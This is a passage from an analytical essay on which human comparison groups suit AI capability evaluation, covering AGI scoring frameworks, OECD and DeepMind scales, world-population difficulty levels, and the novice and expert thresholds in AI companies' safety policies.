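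GPT-5's total score of 57% doesn't show how much its abilities vary. It got 9 or 10 points each for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part. If they scored models by their weakest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Adding up the scores is more informative, but the total depends on how much weight each ability gets. Counting memory storage twice would lower GPT-5's total to 52%.

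The names of the areas can also mislead, because two tests can use the same name for different tasks. GPT-5 got only 4 of the 10 points for working memory in *A Definition of AGI*, while the later GPT-5.4 scored 167 for working memory on ChildAgentEval. The gap probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. ChildAgentEval used strings of digits and letters, while *A Definition of AGI* also includes remembering voices, images and long videos.

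### Levels described in words

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA school tests, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. These are nine scales for abilities such as language, creativity and social interaction, each with five levels described in words. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, like retrieving information with a search engine. Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

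This is close to what Glaser meant by criterion-referenced measurement, and it suits the intended readers, policy makers who don't have time to interpret benchmark scores. The OECD objects that a standard like "outperforms 100% of humans" is abstract and hard to measure. The objection is fair for the Superhuman level but weaker for the Competent level, because evaluators can estimate a median by testing a sample of people.

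A scale that describes its levels still depends on a norm group. Somebody has to decide what "every aspect" of human language or creativity includes, and that depends on whose language and creativity they mean. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A system at level 4 on two scales may therefore be better than most people at one ability and worse than most at the other.

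Experts also had to fill gaps where no good test existed, particularly at the higher levels. They finalised the ratings in November 2024, so they are two years out of date. *From PISA to AI*, a post on the OECD's website, promised an update in early 2026. The ratings describe the state of the art as a whole, so a particular system may lack some of the abilities at the rated level.

Descriptions work better than percentiles when the question is about jobs. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares the nine ratings with what different occupations require, and finds the smallest gaps in administrative work and routine information processing. This comparison requires descriptions of the job and the AI, but not a percentile.

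### Ten percentiles

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 returns to percentiles, but uses the same norm group for every task. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI lacked robust comparisons with people. They list ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

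An evaluator gives AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same tools. Tools matter because a system that can search the web can look up when a treaty was signed, so a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its searching. The evaluator then reports the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues chose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school because real-world situations call for adult knowledge and skills. I find this a convincing reason to leave out children, but a less convincing one to leave out adults who left school at fourteen, since they deal with real-world situations every day. Burnell and colleagues also don't specify which country or countries the sample should represent.

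Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the median on any of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". One above the median on all ten can match at least half the people in the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in it. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best person's score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify.

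Most people would fail the middle standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. In practice, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose a person's score on each faculty is

score = G + S

where G is a general component that all ten scores share and S is a separate component for each faculty. If G and S are normally distributed with an average of zero and the same spread, any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. A person is above all ten medians if all ten values of S are larger than −G. That requires −G to be the smallest of eleven numbers that all follow the same distribution, which happens one time in eleven.

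Under that assumption, ten people in eleven would have what the framework calls significant cognitive weaknesses, and a system that scored above all ten medians would meet a standard that 9% of the sample meet. Evaluators could avoid this confusion by also reporting how many people in the sample do at least as well as the system on every faculty at once.

The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and neither the paper nor Google's announcement contains scores from people. Half the faculties also lacked good tests, so Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due in June 2026. Contestants could try their tests on AI models, but collecting scores from a representative sample of adults remained a separate step. The headline results of Humanity's First Exam don't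 include a comparable human score either.

### Everyone alive

Romero and colleagues propose using the world's whole population as the norm group. Nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every benchmark, so they estimate how such a sample would score.

They start with questions that people have already answered, leaving out any with pictures. The questions include released items from two international school studies, PISA and TIMSS, two reasoning tests from a free collection called ICAR, a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and the questions that Zhou and colleagues used to compare easy and hard tasks. One PISA question gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks how fast Bernard walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds who took the test got the right answer, which is 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4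 kilometres an hour.

A language model then rates how much of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge a question requires, usually from 0 to 5. The ratings follow written descriptions called ADeLe, which several of the same researchers had published in 2025. Bernard's question might require a lot of quantitative reasoning and very little knowledge of social science.

Next, a language model reads the question, its success rate and a description of the people who took the test. It estimates what percentage of the world's population would get the question right, taking account of age, schooling, forgetting, illness and cognitive decline. Romero and colleagues used five models and 27 wordings of the request. Finally, they turn the estimated share p into a difficulty level:

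L = −log_B(p)

The base B determines how much harder each level is than the one below it. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A question that 2% of the world's population can answer (p = 0.02) is at level 1.70 with B = 10 and at level 2.40 with B = 5.1. The second number is higher because the levels are closer together, not because the question is harder, just as a length is a larger number in feet than in metres.

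An AI system's level on this scale depends on how demanding a question it can answer. The level therefore also applies to benchmarks that no person has taken, as long as a language model can rate their questions. No other proposal here offers that, and it would save a lot of money if the estimates were good.

### How good are the estimates?

Nobody knows how the world's population would do on Bernard's question, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women, older people or a single country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. They also recorded the error from using the subgroup's rate without adjustment.

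| | Average error, unadjusted | Average error, adjusted | Correlation, unadjusted | Correlation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning) | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 0.13 | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

The ranges cover the five language models, and an error of 0.03 means 3 percentage points. On ICAR, the adjustment roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, it mostly made the estimates worse. Compared with one country's unadjusted rates, two models had slightly smaller errors and three had larger ones, and all five ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately.

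The TIMSS correlations aren't fully comparable, because the unadjusted figure is an average over countries and the adjusted ones pool all the predictions. But the breakdown by country in the appendix still shows the method failing in some places. The adjusted correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in another that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Egypt. Romero and colleagues present this as evidence that the method fails predictably, where a country is culturally distant from the models' training data. They may be right, but most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries.

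The check is also much easier than the real task, because the subgroup is part of the group whose score the model has to predict. For example, two thirds of the people in the original ICAR sample were women, so the women's success rate already determines most of the overall rate. Predicting the score of all of humanity from 15-year-olds at school requires estimating the scores of people very different from those who took the test.

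Another set of results in the appendix shows how uncertain that step is. It compares each model's estimates for the world with the success rates of the people who took the tests. On TIMSS, the average difference was 9 percentage points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 43 to 45 points for the other four models. An estimate for the world should differ from the pupils' rate if most people know less school science than pupils do, yet Romero and colleagues treat DeepSeek's small difference as a sign of accuracy. Suppose 60% of pupils answer a question correctly. A drop of 9 points puts the world at 51% and the question at level 0.29 (with B = 10), while a drop of 43 points puts it at 17% and level 0.77. There is no data on the world's population to show which is closer.

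### Levels of unequal size

The original ADeLe scales were built on the assumption of a base of about 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues tested this assumption. For each ability, they took the questions on which no other ability was rated higher, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level, and drew a straight line through the averages. If the line has slope m, the fitted base is 10^m. For knowledge, the slope is 0.71, which gives a base of 5.1.

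| Demand | Fitted base | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 0.67 |

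Each extra level on the volume scale divides the number of people who succeed by about 32, while each extra level on the comprehension scale divides it by only 1.6. A system that moves from level 2 to level 3 therefore overtakes a much larger share of the people ahead of it in volume than in comprehension. After correcting for this, Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

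The finding that the bases differ is more reliable than their exact values. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and each line is fitted to at most five averages. For social cognition, the line sloped the wrong way, with higher-rated questions coming out easier, probably because there were too few questions.

The base also gives only the steepness of the line, so converting a level back into a number of people requires the line's starting point as well. From the base alone, a value of 1.26 for spatial reasoning would mean that about a third of humanity can do a level-5 task (1/1.26⁵ ≈ 0.31). But the fitted line starts so high that the share is around 1% or less.

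### Educated adults or everyone?

A world population includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this can make "human-level" easier to reach than it would be with an educated, healthy sample. DeepMind's choice of sample makes it harder to reach. Suppose 30% of the world's population would qualify for DeepMind's sample, and a system outscores 40% of them and 85% of everyone else. The system would outscore about 72% of humanity (0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.85). That puts it comfortably above the median human on the world scale, but it has a "significant cognitive weakness" on DeepMind's.

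Including babies changes the difficulty levels only slightly. Suppose a tenth of the population can't answer any question. Leaving them out multiplies every success rate by 1/0.9, which lowers every level by log_B(1/0.9), or about 0.05 if the base is 10. Including them affects a claim about the median more, because a system that outscores 45% of everyone else outscores 50.5% of the whole population.

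Schooling makes a much larger difference. If educated adults are three times as likely as the general population to get a question right, norming on them lowers the question's level by log_B(3), where B is the scale's base. That is 0.3 of a level for volume (base 32) but 2.3 levels for comprehension (base 1.6). Where the levels are close together, the choice of norm group can affect an AI's level more than its performance does.

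Romero and colleagues reply that they use the world's population only to fix the units, as the makers of the metric system used the size of the Earth to fix the metre. Once the scale exists, anyone can place educated adults, schoolchildren or AI systems on it and compare them directly, so it matters little which population defined it.

I think the reply works for length but only partly for ability. A metre is the same for everyone, but questions keep their order of difficulty across groups only if the test has measurement invariance. The unadjusted TIMSS results suggest that the order is fairly similar between countries, at least among pupils of the same age. Even with a correlation of 0.83, though, many questions could still be easy in one country's schools and hard in another's. The evidence from *LEVANTE-bench* was much less encouraging for comparisons between people and AI systems.

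For most practical purposes I would choose DeepMind's group, mainly because evaluators can recruit and measure it. An employer or a regulator is also more likely to care how a system compares with adults who might otherwise do the task than with a population that includes newborns. The world scale is more suitable where no sample is obviously right, for instance in describing how rare an ability is, but for now it relies on estimates of that rarity from several language models.

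### Profiles and totals

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, kept the idea of rated demands but dropped the claim that levels match fixed shares of the population. They still considered how many people could cope with each level when they wrote their descriptions of levels 0 to 5. They also don't treat level 4 for working memory as equal to level 4 for understanding other minds. One member of the team, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, also worked on the world-population project.

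The researchers illustrate the case for profiles with a high jumper. We learn little from the fact that she has cleared 85% of her jumps unless we know how high the bars were, but if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. To find the equivalent for AI, the researchers had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark questions on 18 abilities. The models' ratings for attention had almost no correlation, so the researchers dropped that ability. This is a bad sign for the attention scale in the table above, although that scale uses different descriptions from the ones the models followed.

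Prunty and colleagues merged abilities that the same questions tended to demand, leaving eight, and estimated six AI systems' levels on each. They also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. The systems' levels varied more across abilities than across model families, and a single total would have hidden most of that variation.

An employer who has to choose one system still needs some way to combine the levels, and the ranking can depend on how. Suppose a job needs language and planning equally:

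| | Language | Planning | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| System B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With an ordinary average, System A's excellent language makes up for its poor planning. With the geometric mean, here the square root of 9 × 1, it does so only partly. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean by default. If the job is to write product descriptions from a finished plan, System A is probably the better choice. If one badly planned delivery can ruin a week's work, the weakest ability matters most. An employer can use the scores to decide which system to try first, but they aren't probabilities of success.

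Profiles also pose a problem because researchers disagree about which abilities to include. *A Definition of AGI* counts speed as one of its ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5 got only 3 of the 10 points for speed. A reader who thinks speed doesn't belong can remove it and get 60% instead of 57%, but only if they have the full profile and not just the total.

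## Which comparison fits which decision?

Speed may not matter to a researcher who leaves a model running overnight, but it matters in a self-driving car that has to spot a cyclist. The right people to compare a system with also depend on what someone has to decide:

| Decision | Question | People to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a dangerous model | Who could do harm with it that they couldn't do before? | novices, and the experts they would otherwise need |
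| Replacing or assisting workers | Is the work good enough for the money? | people who now do the job |
| Releasing a product to the public | Does it fail at things users take for granted? | ordinary adults |
| Studying how abilities develop | Does the system learn as people do? | children of several ages |

### Why safety policies ask about novices and experts

The safety policies of AI companies set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has similar thresholds. Both companies define several of them by human skill:

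| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | meaningful help to a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
| New weapons | an expert could develop one with the model's help, or the model could do all the work itself | a well-funded team could manage without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
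| Faster AI research | like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost |

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

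The novice threshold is about how many people could cause a known kind of harm. Far more people have a science degree than specialist laboratory skills, so a model that gives degree holders those skills greatly increases the number who could try. The expert threshold is about harm that almost nobody can cause today because the necessary skill is so rare.

Both companies also fix a year for the comparison. For its novice threshold, OpenAI counts help beyond the tools of 2021. For its specialist threshold, Anthropic assumes that the team would otherwise have only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed year, a large change could go unnoticed if it came in small steps. Suppose 2% of novices can do some task with the tools of 2021, and each of three new models multiplies that share by 1.5. No model looks like a large change from the one before, but by the third the share is 6.75%, more than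 three times what it was.

### The AI Security Institute's levels

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, grades cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, uses four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year's experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years'. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. In 2025 they completed about half, and a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

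These labels describe the skill a person would need for a task, so they don't mean that a model outscored a group of apprentices or experts. They also went out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, or a factor of about six a year, and two later models were well above that trend.

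In biology and chemistry, the institute did measure people. On its open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models beat that score by up to 60% in relative terms, reaching about 61%. They did far better than the experts but still lost nearly 40% of the points.

### Novices with and without AI

A model that knows as much as an expert may not enable a novice to do an expert's work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76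 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

The whole sequence was too hard for nearly everyone (a floor effect), so too few people in either group succeeded to show whether AI helped. The data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate was also compatible with no effect. The study used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

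In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Those experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so their scores may understate their ability. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of the models.

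Neither study can settle whether a model crosses the novice threshold, partly because the threshold is vague. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't say whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the right background, 0.01% is a hundred people, which could be far too many. But a trial with 77 people in each group would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Even if none of the 77 succeeded, the true success rate could be nearly 4%, since 0.96⁷⁷ is about 0.04.

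Companies therefore tend to act before they have proof. Anthropic added safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk.

### When the experts are too good

Suppose novices score 10 on a test of laboratory knowledge, experts score 70 and a model scores 45. A company that compares the model only with experts will report that it is well below expert level. But a novice using the model might score 40 instead of 10, and the comparison with experts would not show that improvement.

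Anthropic's own assessments show how much the result depends on the comparison group. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds. According to a report on Webull, Anthropic stopped short of saying in its August 2026 risk report that its models could replace the scarce specialists. If the policy had included only the specialist threshold, a reader could have concluded that the models posed no new danger from weapons.

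An expert comparison is still worth making because it is cheaper than an eight-week trial, doesn't risk teaching participants dangerous skills, and provides direct evidence about whether a model could replace a specialist. But it can't answer the question about novices. McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to state which result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which would force them to say whose performance matters.

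### People who do the job now

An employer thinking of replacing workers should compare the model with the people who now do the job, at their usual quality and cost. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a similar comparison. A model meets it if it can fully substitute for the company's entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. An ordinary employer probably wouldn't pay five times as much for the same work, but an AI company might, because it could run thousands of copies at once.

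OpenAI's High threshold for the same risk is based on how much the model's assistance adds to what the company's researchers could do in 2024, so the right test compares researchers with the model to researchers without it. A model could pass that test even if it couldn't do the job alone. OpenAI judged in 2026 that its GPT-5.6 models had not reached this threshold, although they had reached the one for biology.

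Even a company that knows its own staff well may find it hard to judge whether a model could replace them. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its AI research threshold, as then defined, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Comparing a model with the wrong people can lead to a harmful decision. Suppose a hospital's translators make a misleading error in 2% of consent forms, and a model does so in 10%. The supplier tests the model against bilingual volunteers, who make such errors in 20% of forms, and advertises it as "twice as reliable as people". If the hospital believes this and replaces its translators with the model, it will get about 100 misleading forms a year instead of 20 for every 1,000 it translates annually.

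The opposite mistake is to compare the model with the best medical translators in the country, who make errors in 0.5% of forms. A better model with an error rate of 1% would fail that comparison, and the hospital would keep a service that makes twice as many errors as the model.

Cost can reverse the decision again. Suppose a translator charges $60 a form and the first model, with its 10% error rate, costs $1 a form. A bilingual nurse can check each form for $25 and send the bad ones to the translator. If the nurse catches every error, a form costs $1 + $25 + 0.1 × $60 = $32 on average. The model alone is a poor replacement for the translator, but with a checker it does the job for about half the price. An employer can find this out by using GDPval's blind comparison method with its own staff's ordinary work instead of work by selected professionals.

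### Failures that users don't expect

People who use a public product rarely check its answers to easy questions. A user may well seek a second opinion on a chatbot's answer about a tax treaty, but will probably just turn up on whatever date the chatbot reads from a hospital letter. For this decision, evaluators therefore need tasks that ordinary adults find easy.

Averages are a poor guide here because they can hide a weakness in one kind of task. If a tenth of all requests involve reading a photograph, an assistant that is right 95% of the time overall might be right on only 59% of those requests and 99% of the rest (0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95). Someone who mainly sends it photographs of letters would see it fail about two times in five. Humanity's First Exam requires a model to be right every time, a scoring rule meant to expose weaknesses like this.

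A developer also has to test the product under the conditions in which people will use it. A model may read printed dates perfectly but fail on a crumpled letter under a kitchen light. Burnell and colleagues say their proposed tests don't replace evaluating a system on the work it will do.

Comparing an AI system with ordinary adults helps reveal surprising failures, but their performance isn't always the right pass mark. An app that describes photographs to blind people may make more mistakes than a sighted adult and still be very useful to someone who has no sighted adult to ask. Its developer should find out which mistakes are dangerous, such as misreading a medicine label, and compare the rest with what users can manage without the app.

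### When children are the right comparison

Researchers who study learning want to know how an ability develops, which they can't learn from adults' scores. Suppose children learn to name objects, then to follow simple sentences, and then to work out what someone else believes. By testing copies of models saved during training, researchers might find that one model acquired these abilities in the same order as children and another in the reverse order. If both models ended up with perfect scores, researchers who compared only those final scores with adults' would see no difference between the models.

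*DEVBENCH* and *LEVANTE-bench* collected children's answers for this purpose, which doesn't require giving a model an age. Researchers can also run experiments on models that nobody could do on children. For example, they can train one model on text alone and another on text and pictures, and see which abilities develop late or not at all. If the text-only model still learns words in the same order as children, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the order doesn't depend on seeing things. The model may reach the same order in a different way.

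Children's scores can also matter for a product meant to imitate or teach children, such as a simulated pupil for training teachers. The scores have no obvious role in deciding whether a model can help make a weapon or translate a consent form.

### Is a human group necessary?

Engineers test a bridge against the load it must carry, not against a person's strength. The strongest argument for testing AI the same way is that human performance may have little to do with what is safe. Human performance also varies with pay, training and tools, so it is a less stable standard than a required error rate. And once a system is better than everyone, human scores can't show by how much.

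A fixed criterion works well when the harm doesn't depend on the user's skill. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It would be just as dangerous however well human hackers scored on the same systems.

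The approach works less well when people have to act on what a model produces. The AI Security Institute grades AI-written laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. The institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of the instructions could work. But a novice may not be able to follow instructions that a trained scientist can, so the grade can't show how many people a model would help.

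A fixed limit on errors can also do harm when the alternative is a person. If the hospital requires a model to make errors in fewer than 1% of forms, it will reject one that makes them in 1.5% and keep using translators who make them in 2%. A sensible limit often depends on how well people do now. Low error rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tries without a failure.

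Some criteria that don't seem to involve people still rely on a human norm. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research is for AI progress to double in speed, so that one year brings two years' worth of normal progress. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would then grow 81-fold. The normal pace here is that of human researchers working without much help from AI.

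The hardest problem is finding a number that keeps its meaning. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, and lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures it on private code. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76 (roughly 2.1).

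Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so their numbers can't be compared. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns later in training. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would treat the two models the same, and Kaplan warned that such a limit would push companies towards the later kinds of training, which may be more dangerous.

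OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, framed their own proposal in terms of human ability a week after Pachocki's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Human scores could mark the point at which a system overtakes the best person. No human scores would exist above that point, so the later limits would need a fixed criterion, and perplexity is the one OpenAI has offered so far.
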